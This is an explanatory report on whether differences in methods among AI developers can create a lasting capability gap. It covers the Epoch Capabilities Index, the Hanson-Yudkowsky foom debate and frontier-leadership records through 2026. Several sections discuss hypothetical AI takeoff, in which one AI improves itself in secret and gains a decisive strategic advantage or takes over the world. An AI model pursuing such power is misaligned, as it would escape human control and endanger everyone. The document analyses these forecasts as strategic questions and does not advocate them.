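# Whether technical divergence among AI developers can produce a lasting capability gap

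## What is a lasting capability gap, and how could technical differences create one?

A capability gap is the difference, at one moment, between what two developers' best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, measured on some scale. The developers are mostly companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. They read the same published research and train broadly similar systems, but they build them differently, and each keeps some of its know-how secret. Technical divergence means differences in design, training method and know-how, not in money or the number of chips a developer owns.

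Some writers expect copying, rediscovery and spending to close every gap that technical divergence opens. Others think one developer could find something the rest cannot match in time. The disagreement matters for competition between companies and between states, and most of all for forecasts in which AI improves very quickly once it reaches human level.

### Models, compute and benchmarks

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs trillions of tokens (short fragments of text) through the function and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next token better. Later rounds of training reward answers that are correct or useful.

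A model's architecture is the structure that determines how information flows from input to output. Almost every large language model uses a variant of the transformer architecture. Developers who share this architecture can still differ in training method, for example in the text they select or the answers they reward. A paradigm is a whole approach to building AI, broader than an architecture or a training method. Training large language models is one of several paradigms that researchers have tried.

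Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a standard approximation of six operations for every parameter and every token:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Effective compute is this number multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, so it measures better methods and more chips in the same unit. If a new method lets a developer reach a given level of performance with half the operations, the developer has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

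Researchers measure a trained model's capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

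Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation, which comes from educational testing, where pupils who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Each model has a capability, C, each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the results it has collected. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150.

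### Gap and lag

People usually state a lead in months: one company is "half a year ahead" of another. This is a calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. It is a different quantity from the capability gap, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of rivalry between two AI powers, takes care to define the two separately. When progress is steady, a simple relation connects them:

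calendar lag = capability gap / speed of the frontier

The frontier is the highest capability that any AI system has reached at a given date. Epoch AI estimates, using data from 1 September 2026, that the frontier on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer 7 points behind the leader is about six months behind. If progress were ten times faster, at 140 points a year, a developer that was 7 points behind and kept pace would reach the leader's present level in about 18 days, although the capability gap between their systems would be just as large.

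The speed of progress has already changed once. Epoch finds that scores rose by only 6 points a year for models without "reasoning", which is training to work through a problem at length before answering. At that earlier rate, a 7-point gap would have meant a lag of 14 months.

Conversely, when progress accelerates, a constant lag in time means a growing gap in capability. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the leading developer takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It covers about half of that distance in the last three months but, by Gan's formula, only roughly 4 per cent in the first three. A follower that stays exactly three months behind on the same path therefore trails by about 4 per cent of the distance early on and by about half at the end.

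A gap in index points is also not enough to tell how different two systems are in use. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's index score rises, its score rises slowly on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and quickly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. By Epoch's formula, models at 150 and 143 on the index should score about 59 and 45 per cent on WeirdML, but about 72 and 38 per cent on ARC-AGI. Epoch also notes that, when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes successfully half the time. If this correspondence still held, a 7-point lead would mean a time horizon about 2.6 times as long.

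Small gaps on this scale are unreliable. Epoch's table puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, but the 90 per cent interval around each score is about six points wide, so these scores don't show which model was better. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, do this more than others. If so, the published scores understate how far those models trail. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more fundamentally that the size of a point, as with IQ, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, and that equal steps in the index need not be equal steps in ability. The ECI can show that one system is well ahead of another, but it is a poor guide to whether a 7-point gap in 2026 represents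 the same difference in ability as a 7-point gap in 2024.

### Where a lead comes from

A developer can be ahead because of its methods, compute, data, or its people and how it organises them. Rivals close each kind of lead differently.

Method covers the architecture, the training procedure and related recipes, including those for filtering text or generating new training material. Only a lead in method strictly counts as technical divergence. A rival can end that lead by learning the method, which may take an afternoon or years.

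Compute means chips, data centres and electricity. A rival that wants more has to find the money and then wait for delivery and construction, even if it knows exactly what the leader did. Data can be a separate source of a gap when one developer holds material that others lack, such as records of how millions of customers use its products. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, describes a "deployment flywheel" in which wide use generates data, the data improve the system, and the better system attracts wider use. Differences in talent and organisation can give two teams different results from the same recipe and the same chips. Very large training runs fail in many small ways, and an experienced team loses less time to these failures.

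The four overlap. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a developer with more chips can run more experiments and will probably find more of them. Skilled staff find the methods and may take them to a new employer. A strong model can generate training data for the next one, which turns an advantage in method into an advantage in data.

Technical divergence is hard to measure because it overlaps with a developer's other advantages. Mertens and colleagues attribute differences in performance between models to training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer, and a remainder specific to each model. The developer's effect, which they call "secret sauce", is the extra performance that one company gets from the same compute at the same date. It includes training techniques, but also high-quality datasets, engineering skill and teacher models (stronger models whose outputs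 help to train others). A large developer effect is therefore evidence that a company has some advantage beyond its chips, but it doesn't show that the company has an algorithm nobody else has.

### What a lasting gap from method requires

Technical divergence can produce a lasting gap only if the advantage is large, rivals cannot copy or rediscover it in time, and no rival overtakes the leader by other means.

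Suppose that two developers have equal compute, that the compute of both doubles every six months (the rate Gan assumes), and that the leader's methods are three times as efficient. The follower will reach the leader's present effective compute when its own compute has tripled, which takes about nine and a half months. If the leader's methods were only 20 per cent more efficient, the lag would be about seven weeks. Improvements in methods across the whole field would shorten both lags. A single advantage that never leaks would keep the lag constant, so the lead could last even if the advantage did not grow.

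Most technical advantages leak, or rivals rediscover them. Staff move, researchers publish, and a rival can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a practice called distillation. Other teams can also learn where to look just from hearing that something works. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released its own, R1, which Epoch scores at 139.7, above OpenAI's first preview (135.8) but below the full version released in December (142.7). If every method became common property six months after its discovery, a developer could be at most about six months ahead from its methods alone, and it would have to keep inventing to maintain that lead.

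A developer can keep its methods secret and still lose its lead. A rival with three times the compute offsets a threefold advantage in method without learning anything about it. Better methods can also make up for less compute. The companion essay to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that R1 appeared to match American frontier models through efficiency gains at a time when US export controls restricted the chips DeepSeek could buy. A rival may also find a different, better method, which would make the leader's secret much less valuable even if it never leaked.

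Sceptics doubt that one developer could gain a lasting lead, because a single project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and trade and technology theft will spread what it does produce. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) describes this view in order to dispute it. The sceptics' argument is strong where rivals share their results, but weaker where they keep secrets from one another as well as from the leader, because the leader then only has to out-innovate each rival separately, not all of them combined.

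### How long is "lasting"?

How long a capability gap must last to count as lasting depends on what the lead is for. In a market, a few months can be enough to win customers and revenue. The top capability score also changes quickly. In Epoch's table, thirteen reasoning models in turn set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks.

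For a government, the relevant timescale is closer to years, because chip factories, weapons programmes and laws take years. Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a time-limited lead, from a decisive economic advantage, in which the lead reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance "on relevant strategic timescales". A lasting gap does not have to be decisive in this sense. A lead that stays the same size for five years would be lasting by any ordinary standard, even if it never reinforced itself.

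The third yardstick is takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, describes it as the passage from a threshold, often put at human level, to a superintelligent system able to control the fate of civilisation. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, and a rapid one takes months or less. The worry is that whoever leads during takeoff could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible.

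How much capability it takes to dominate the world depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of a reading group on Bostrom's book discussed whether the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945 would have been enough. One thought that the United States could have used its few bombs to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the country could have done it, no small group inside the project could have. Her point also applies to AI companies, which operate inside states that have armies and police.

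A developer's lead therefore has to be measured against the speed of the takeoff. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI system or many would end up with power, compares the time the first system needs to gain power with the lag before the next one arrives. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind on the same path would have covered less than a third of the distance when the leader finished. If the same path took ten years at an even pace, six months would be a twentieth of it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in Grace's reading group, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

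## Why did Yudkowsky expect incompatible designs to favour one project, and why did Hanson disagree?

The first long argument over whether one AI project could leave all the others behind took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a single AI to improve itself from obscurity to overwhelming power. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he declined to put numbers on the process and summed up his forecast as "AI go FOOM". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected the gains to spread across many AI systems and their owners. They debated live in June 2011, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013.

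In *Wrapping Up*, his summary of the dispute, Hanson thought it worth watching for a transition, some time in the next century, to economic growth a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's. The transition would take several years. He doubted that one AI could grow as fast as Yudkowsky imagined, but he said their main disagreement was about "locality", meaning whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole field.

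### Why gains would stay inside one project

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that intelligence is mostly architecture, which he makes in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from 11 December 2008. He uses "architecture" to mean the basic design of a mind, including how it learns and reasons, which is broader than the structure of a language model. His main example is the Bayesian network, a map of which things influence which others, with rules for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. A system that looks for causes in this way can learn many facts for itself without anyone typing them in.

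He also maintains that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. At the 2011 debate he estimated that about ten were still missing, and thought that perhaps only one or two of them were important. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he compares the AI research of his day with alchemy. Alchemists memorised many uses for acid. Once scientists understood chemistry, the work became much easier and they had a better idea of what was possible.

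A team with that kind of understanding would not need a large company behind it. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed mind would learn from little data, so a few programmers acting as teachers, and later the material available electronically, would be enough. He guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind of roughly human ability. If he was right, a rival would already have enough chips and data, so getting more of them would not close the gap.

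*Permitted Possibilities and Locality* explains why Yudkowsky thought a rival could not acquire what the leader's AI had learned. In 2008, nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. A chess programmer could get databases of past games, but the program still had to do its own learning from them. Even two copies of the same program would have difficulty sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further ideas on it, so the two would end up thinking in different internal languages. They could work out a common language by starting from things both had seen, but this would take effort, and between programs with different architectures the effort would be enormous. Yudkowsky had seen the designs that researchers presented at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do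 most of what people can do), and found it very hard to imagine any two of them trading knowledge directly.

The same barrier applies to improvements in a program's code. An AI that rewrites part of itself benefits at once, but an AI with different code can't use the change until someone translates it. Yudkowsky allowed that a general algorithm might be worth selling. But an AI that could understand such an algorithm, see what it was for and build it into its own design would already be able to do AI theory. In *Hard Takeoff*, published the previous day, he had said that the fastest part of the takeoff begins when an AI gains that ability. AIs would therefore be able to trade insights only once one of them was already pulling ahead of the others. Until then, each AI's improvements, and the further gains built on them, would benefit only that AI.

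He made one exception, for AIs that share a design and whose makers built them to exchange what they learn. This favours a large developer, which can run many copies of one model and let them share with each other but not with its rivals. He was less sure about the timing, but he thought that AIs would have to become very sophisticated before further sophistication made sharing easier, and he doubted that they would reach that point before takeoff began.

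The argument concerns exchange between AIs and is much weaker for exchange between people. Incompatible architectures do little to stop a researcher at a rival company from reading about a general idea, or hearing it from a new colleague, and rebuilding it in their own system. Yudkowsky's project would need either great speed or secrecy to keep a lead over human imitators.

Yudkowsky also argued that people would be in trouble even if the AIs traded freely. Human brains cannot take in new code, so humanity would be like a country that cannot receive investment or adopt new technology. In the comments on *Wrapping Up*, he told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not outrun one another than to argue that they would not collectively outrun people. AIs could outrun people even if all developers stayed level with one another.

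### Why Hanson expected developers to share

Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (its many small, modular features). He thought that most of a mind's ability lies in its content. In *Shared AI Wins* he points out that nobody could build a working cell, ecosystem or developed economy from a good structure alone, because each also contains a vast number of details that accumulated over time. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He had more hope for Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday facts by hand as logical statements to give AI programs a starting stock of common knowledge.

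Yudkowsky suggested that a growing baby receives raw data. Hanson agreed, but replied that its genes also predispose it to look for certain sorts of patterns, and its parents direct its attention and tell it a great deal. He counted anything that helps a mind focus its attention well as content. Yudkowsky answered that he pictured an AI in much the same way, only with less built in at the start. Yudkowsky would class knowing to look for causes as architecture, while Hanson would apparently class it as content. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as architecture and what counts as content, which also makes it hard to say afterwards who was right.

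The distinction matters because content, as Hanson defines it, comes in pieces that developers can copy, sell or add one at a time. If most of an AI's ability comes from such pieces, a developer that falls behind can catch up by buying or copying them. It has to start again if most of the ability comes from a design that works only as a whole.

Hanson replied that incompatible designs are typical of young technologies. Almost every new technology, he wrote, first appears in a wide variety of styles and then settles on one that later seems obvious. His examples of abandoned styles include steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail. Developers gradually learn what works better, customers and suppliers gather around the popular approach, and those who persist with odd standards tend to be marginalised. He described the researchers at Yudkowsky's conferences as "visionaries", who always choose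 incompatible approaches, and said that companies selling software try much harder to follow standards and reuse one another's work.

On this point the two men swapped their usual roles. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson had urged Yudkowsky to rely on concepts that had already worked on familiar cases, while Yudkowsky thought that a future with non-human minds would break patterns taken from human history. But Yudkowsky based his claim that AIs would not trade on the state of AI research in 2008, and left it to others to show why that would change. Hanson argued that it would, based on the history of other technologies.

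*Wrapping Up* describes the industry Hanson had in mind, in which many AI developers serve real customers, follow common standards and share content. Their systems improve mainly by accumulating more content, at a rate that depends on how much they already have. The sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. If ten equal projects pool everything they learn, an eleventh that works alone has to learn ten times as fast as any one of them to keep up.

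The ten projects lose their advantage if they do not share with each other, because the eleventh then only has to outdo each of them separately. Hanson expected developers to share, partly because it benefits them and partly because they can't prevent it. In *Friendly Projects vs. Products* he adds that projects worried about losing a race can merge, agree to exchange information or buy shares in each other, though he named distrust as the main reason such arrangements might fail. He also expected leaks and common standards to narrow the differences even if nobody intends to cooperate. Leaks and standards reduce the capability gap, whereas buying shares only spreads the profits of a lead.

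### How much would the insights have to add up to?

Hanson reduced the disagreement to two questions, which were how powerful architecture is in AI and how many architectural insights someone can find how quickly. As an example, he supposed that there are twenty deep insights, each of which makes the system twice as effective and gives the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would make the system 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective.

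Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough. In *What Core Argument?* he estimates that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10²⁰), or more than sixty doublings, to go from insignificance to taking over the world. He was measuring total capacity to get things done, roughly as economists measure output. The world has about 10¹⁰ people, so an AI would need about 10¹⁰ times one person's capacity to overpower them all, and it would start far below the capacity of one person.

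Yudkowsky did not accept the figure. He imagined programmers working for some years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule). More growth would follow. Hanson's twenty insights would give a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude, which is enough to get from the critical point to nanotechnology even at Yudkowsky's highest estimate. The two were not measuring quite the same quantity, but much of the difference comes from how they expected an AI to win. Hanson thought it would have to outweigh the whole world economy, whereas Yudkowsky thought it would have to reach one decisive technology before anyone else.

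A merely lasting lead requires far less. Suppose again that two developers have equal compute, which doubles every six months. Each time the leader secretly doubles its efficiency, it moves another six months ahead. If only one developer had ten insights, each as powerful as Hanson supposed, it would be five years ahead, as long as its rivals found no improvements of their own. With one such insight, it would be six months ahead. Whether technical divergence can produce a lasting gap therefore depends heavily on whether the insights come in a cluster that one developer can find before the others find any.

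Neither man had direct evidence about this. Yudkowsky argued from evolution that a fairly small change in a brain can make an enormous difference to what it can do. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people can do things that no number of chimpanzees could. He also saw no reason to think human intelligence was near any limit. Scientists spend much of their time on false leads and on ideas they are reluctant to give up, and he estimated that correcting such flaws alone would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster.

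Hanson agreed that evolution had probably left large improvements in architecture to find, but he replied that this gave no indication of how quickly anyone would find them or how much architecture contributes compared with content. He compared this to seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that architecture had let humans overtake animals with millions of years' more experience. Hanson argued that if someone gave a group of people better brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has far more accumulated culture. The comparison with chimpanzees supports either argument, since the change that set humans apart also allowed them to accumulate knowledge.

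When Hanson complained that the record of powerful insights in AI did not look encouraging, Yudkowsky asked him to distinguish whether compact insights exist from whether a group of a given size is likely to find them in reasonable time. The distinction also matters to whether one project can keep a lead. A few simple ideas may well explain most of intelligence, but they would not create a lasting gap if several groups found them at about the same time, or if they were so simple that a rival could learn them from a single conversation.

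### Two years in secret

Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which an AI takes over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that the core of his argument did not depend on such speed and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. He measured time in computer operations performed one after another. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ of these in a week and about 10¹⁷ in two years, and he thought that either number might be enough for an AI to redesign itself.

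Rivals, however, could do much more in two years than in a week. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. He had already warned that most people who took a plan for an all-powerful AI seriously would see it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

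Yudkowsky's answer deals only with concealment. Over two years, a rival that knows nothing about the project can make the same discovery independently, and one that learns only that something has worked may guess the rest. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released the first. A takeoff of a few weeks leaves rivals almost no time for this, so Yudkowsky needed to assume little about secrecy. If the project took two years, he had to assume both that nothing important leaked and that nobody else was close.

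### AlphaGo Zero and the size of discoveries

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, on the LessWrong Wiki, records that the two men returned to the subject in 2017. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go far better than any person by playing only against itself, without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw this as strong evidence for his side because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge of Go and had improved very quickly without even redesigning itself.

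In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson described the dispute as one about "lumpiness". One team could jump far ahead if AI progress came in a few large packages, but research on innovation shows that most of the value usually comes from many small ones. He argued that a single large gain should change our estimate of this pattern as little as a single large earthquake changes our estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. Two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence. Go is also unusually well suited to a program that learns alone, because the rules are complete and the program can generate as many games as it needs.

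When Yudkowsky asked what could change his mind short of the end of the world, Hanson proposed a test that anyone could run. Papers that report larger advances tend to receive more citations, and most fields have a similar distribution of citations among papers after adjusting for the field's average citation count. If AI research were unusually lumpy, with more of its progress coming from a few large advances, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson predicted that citations of recent machine-learning papers would follow the usual distribution.

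This test is weaker than it seems. Researchers tend to cite papers that others have already cited, and that habit could produce a similar pattern in every field, however large its discoveries. Hanson noted that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of the advance, though he thought this unlikely. The test also misses what companies keep secret, which is the knowledge most likely to give one of them a lead. And many small steps can lead to one large jump in results. A commenter gave the example of the first atomic bomb, which required many improvements that produced no explosion individually but together produced one equal to 22,000 tonnes of TNT. But a rival that had taken most of the same steps would not have been far behind.

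### How the predictions have fared

The debate can fairly be judged by whose readers would have been more surprised by the years that followed. Hanson's readers would have been wrong about Cyc, which no leading AI system uses. Hanson also thought that emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, were slightly more likely than hand-written AI to come first, and they seem no closer than in 2008.

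Yudkowsky's readers would not have expected AI to need as much compute as it did. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the important results depended on it. His defenders reply that researchers in 2008 could have made a lot of progress on the hardware of the time if they had known today's methods. That may be true, but no small group discovered those methods early and used them to pull ahead.

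Hanson's prediction about AI designs was also more accurate. They converged on the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. The incompatibility that Yudkowsky saw as a barrier to sharing improvements between programs is now much less of a problem for developers.

People revisiting the debate disagree most about whether developers can transfer what one neural network has learned to another. Those who side with Hanson point out that developers routinely reuse one network's internal representations in another, and can connect a language model to an image model. If two models started from the same parent, developers can sometimes combine their skills just by averaging their parameters. Those who side with Yudkowsky reply that averaging works only for models with a shared parent. If one language model has learned a fact that a separately trained model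 has not, nobody can simply extract the fact from the first and insert it into the second. When developers change the architecture, they usually train the new model from scratch. One answer is that developers have had little reason to combine language models, since most were trained on much the same text.

Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to the truth about compatibility, because separately trained models store their knowledge in forms that don't fit together. This makes it harder to copy knowledge directly from one model to another. But his conclusion doesn't follow, and incompatibility hasn't kept gains inside one project. Distillation uses only a model's answers, so it works even between models with nothing in common internally, and published papers and new staff carry methods between projects however much their designs differ.

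The evidence on content is mixed in a way that neither man predicted. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which developers select carefully. Google credited more people (18) with the data for PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, than with the architecture. This supports Hanson's view that AI has to inherit what people already know. Yet developers give models this knowledge by feeding raw text into a fairly simple general architecture, which is close to the method he had dismissed as fantasy.

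It is just as hard to say whether progress came from a few insights or many. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred small ways, which sounds like Hanson's account. But the transformer is one simple idea that changed the whole field. Google's researchers published it in 2017, so anyone could use it, and it gave nobody a lasting monopoly.

Hanson has kept to his general view. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes a later summary in which he expects a transition of about a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He still argues that growth will be steady because innovations are typically tiny compared with the whole economy.

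In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation from September 2021, Yudkowsky judged that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than he himself had argued. Systems had become general with surprisingly little architectural complexity, and had improved quickly as developers added compute. He concluded that AI could gain abilities fast without redesigning itself, and that it might stay below superintelligence for a while. But if AI improves this way, the leading developer's advantage is much less exclusive than the handful of private insights Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, because rivals can also buy compute and copy a simple architecture.

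## How long have leads between AI developers lasted?

Since 2023, no AI developer has kept its best released model unmatched for a full year. OpenAI came closest, with GPT-4. Rivals have usually matched each later record within three or four months, although OpenAI set most of those records. Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models have trailed further behind, by four to nine months on most recent estimates. These figures are based on public scores of released models, and they vary considerably with the choice of index and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

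### How long single models have led

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a Decoder article on an analysis by Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, reports that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and by mid-2026 the lead had changed 17 times. The median model led for about seven weeks.

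GPT-4's lead lasted a year partly because the frontier hardly moved, and it narrowed well before the year ended. When GPT-4 came out, the strongest model from another company in Epoch AI's table, Meta's LLaMA-65B, was more than 16 points behind. By August 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant had come within about 5 points. Nobody closed the remaining gap for another six months, but OpenAI did not extend its lead, since the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Epoch dates to January 2024 scores slightly below the original GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus then took the record by only 0.3 points.

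### How long companies have led

A model loses the record when any developer, including its own, releases a better one. In Epoch's table, OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 record changes up to June 2026. The other nine moved the record to a different company.

Counting days by company changes how stable the lead appears. The table below does this with Epoch's scores and release dates. It also includes the two records set since, by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

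| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024 | 352 days | 0 | 0 |
| 29 February to 12 September 2024 | 72 days | 124 days | 0 |
| 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026 | 596 days | 0 | 39 days |
| 9 June to 9 November 2026 | 67 days | 86 days | 0 |
| Whole period | 1,087 days (81%) | 210 days (16%) | 39 days (3%) |

In the 21 months that began with the first reasoning models, OpenAI also held the record on 596 of 635 days, or 94 per cent. Google held it on the other days, 16 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, but Google first made it available on 25 March. Using that date lowers OpenAI's share to 93 per cent.

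Over those 596 days, OpenAI's best model led the best model from any other company by an average of only 3 points, or about eleven weeks of progress at the trend of 14 points a year. The lead reached 7.5 points when OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, but Anthropic had cut it to 0.9 by the end of February 2025. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points. Many of the daily leads were within the uncertainty of the scores, so OpenAI may not have been ahead on those days.

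Some of OpenAI's records also belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. Leaving those out would not change which company led on any day, but it would reduce OpenAI's margin over Google in the winter of 2025–26 to a quarter of a point. Which company led also depends on the edition of the index. In the scores that Epoch used in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has 156.6, which gave Google the record for two weeks in February and March. In the September edition, the model has 154.6 and never led. Globaia, a website that tracks AI progress with Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of the record between companies up to Fable 5.2's score of 174, while the scores used for the table above give 11.

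A better measure of how long a lead lasts is the time until any rival catches up. Ten OpenAI models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The median time until another company released a model that scored at least as high was 108 days. Rivals matched GPT-5 Pro after only 42 days and GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. The longest wait was 216 days, for o3, although Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of its score after 84.

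OpenAI's margin did not grow over these 21 months. It averaged 3.5 points in the company's first unbroken run at the top, 2.4 in the second and 3.1 in the third. If each advance had made the next one easier for OpenAI than for its rivals, the margin should have widened. Instead, OpenAI seems to have kept reaching new levels of performance about three months before its rivals, whether because of better methods, more compute or earlier release dates.

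### The lead from June to December 2026

Anthropic ended OpenAI's third run as record holder on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 beat the record by 0.8 points. OpenAI retook the record in September with GPT-6 Astra and held it for 67 days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored Fable 5.2 at 174 and Astra at 169.

Five points is a large step by recent standards, about four months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June 2026, gives about 168 for early November, and the upper end of its 90 per cent range is almost exactly 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore unusually strong but not clearly off the trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research, but note that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

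Epoch had just changed how it computes the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical model that gives better-founded ranges and allows direct comparisons between two AI models. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Under the new method, Astra has a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released less than three weeks later, is 72 per cent. OpenAI still held the record in October, but there was about a 28 per cent chance that Anthropic already had the better model.

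A second index, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, gives a different order of leaders. It combines selected benchmarks into a score between 0 and 100. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and said that it ranked first on this index, with 59. OpenAI and Anthropic had been ahead for most of the year. Fable 5.2 came out twelve days later and, according to PYMNTS, took first place with 65. Carbon never held the record on the ECI, where Fable 5.2 took it directly from Astra. In the first week of November, Google therefore led on the Intelligence Index and OpenAI led on the ECI.

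OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. A new model can be the most capable by some measures without giving its developer much advantage with users.

### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag was in spring 2024, when Chinese developers first passed GPT-4. At the time of the analysis, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

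Chinese developers narrowed the gap in the summer of 2026. The best Chinese model in Epoch's September table is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July with a score of 157.3. OpenAI had passed that score on 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 months when Kimi K3 was released. The lag grows daily until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and by 1 September it was almost six months. Much of the variation in published estimates comes from whether the lag was measured just after a release or just before the next one.

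Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparing open-weight and closed models gives similar results. Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by three months, with a gap of about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

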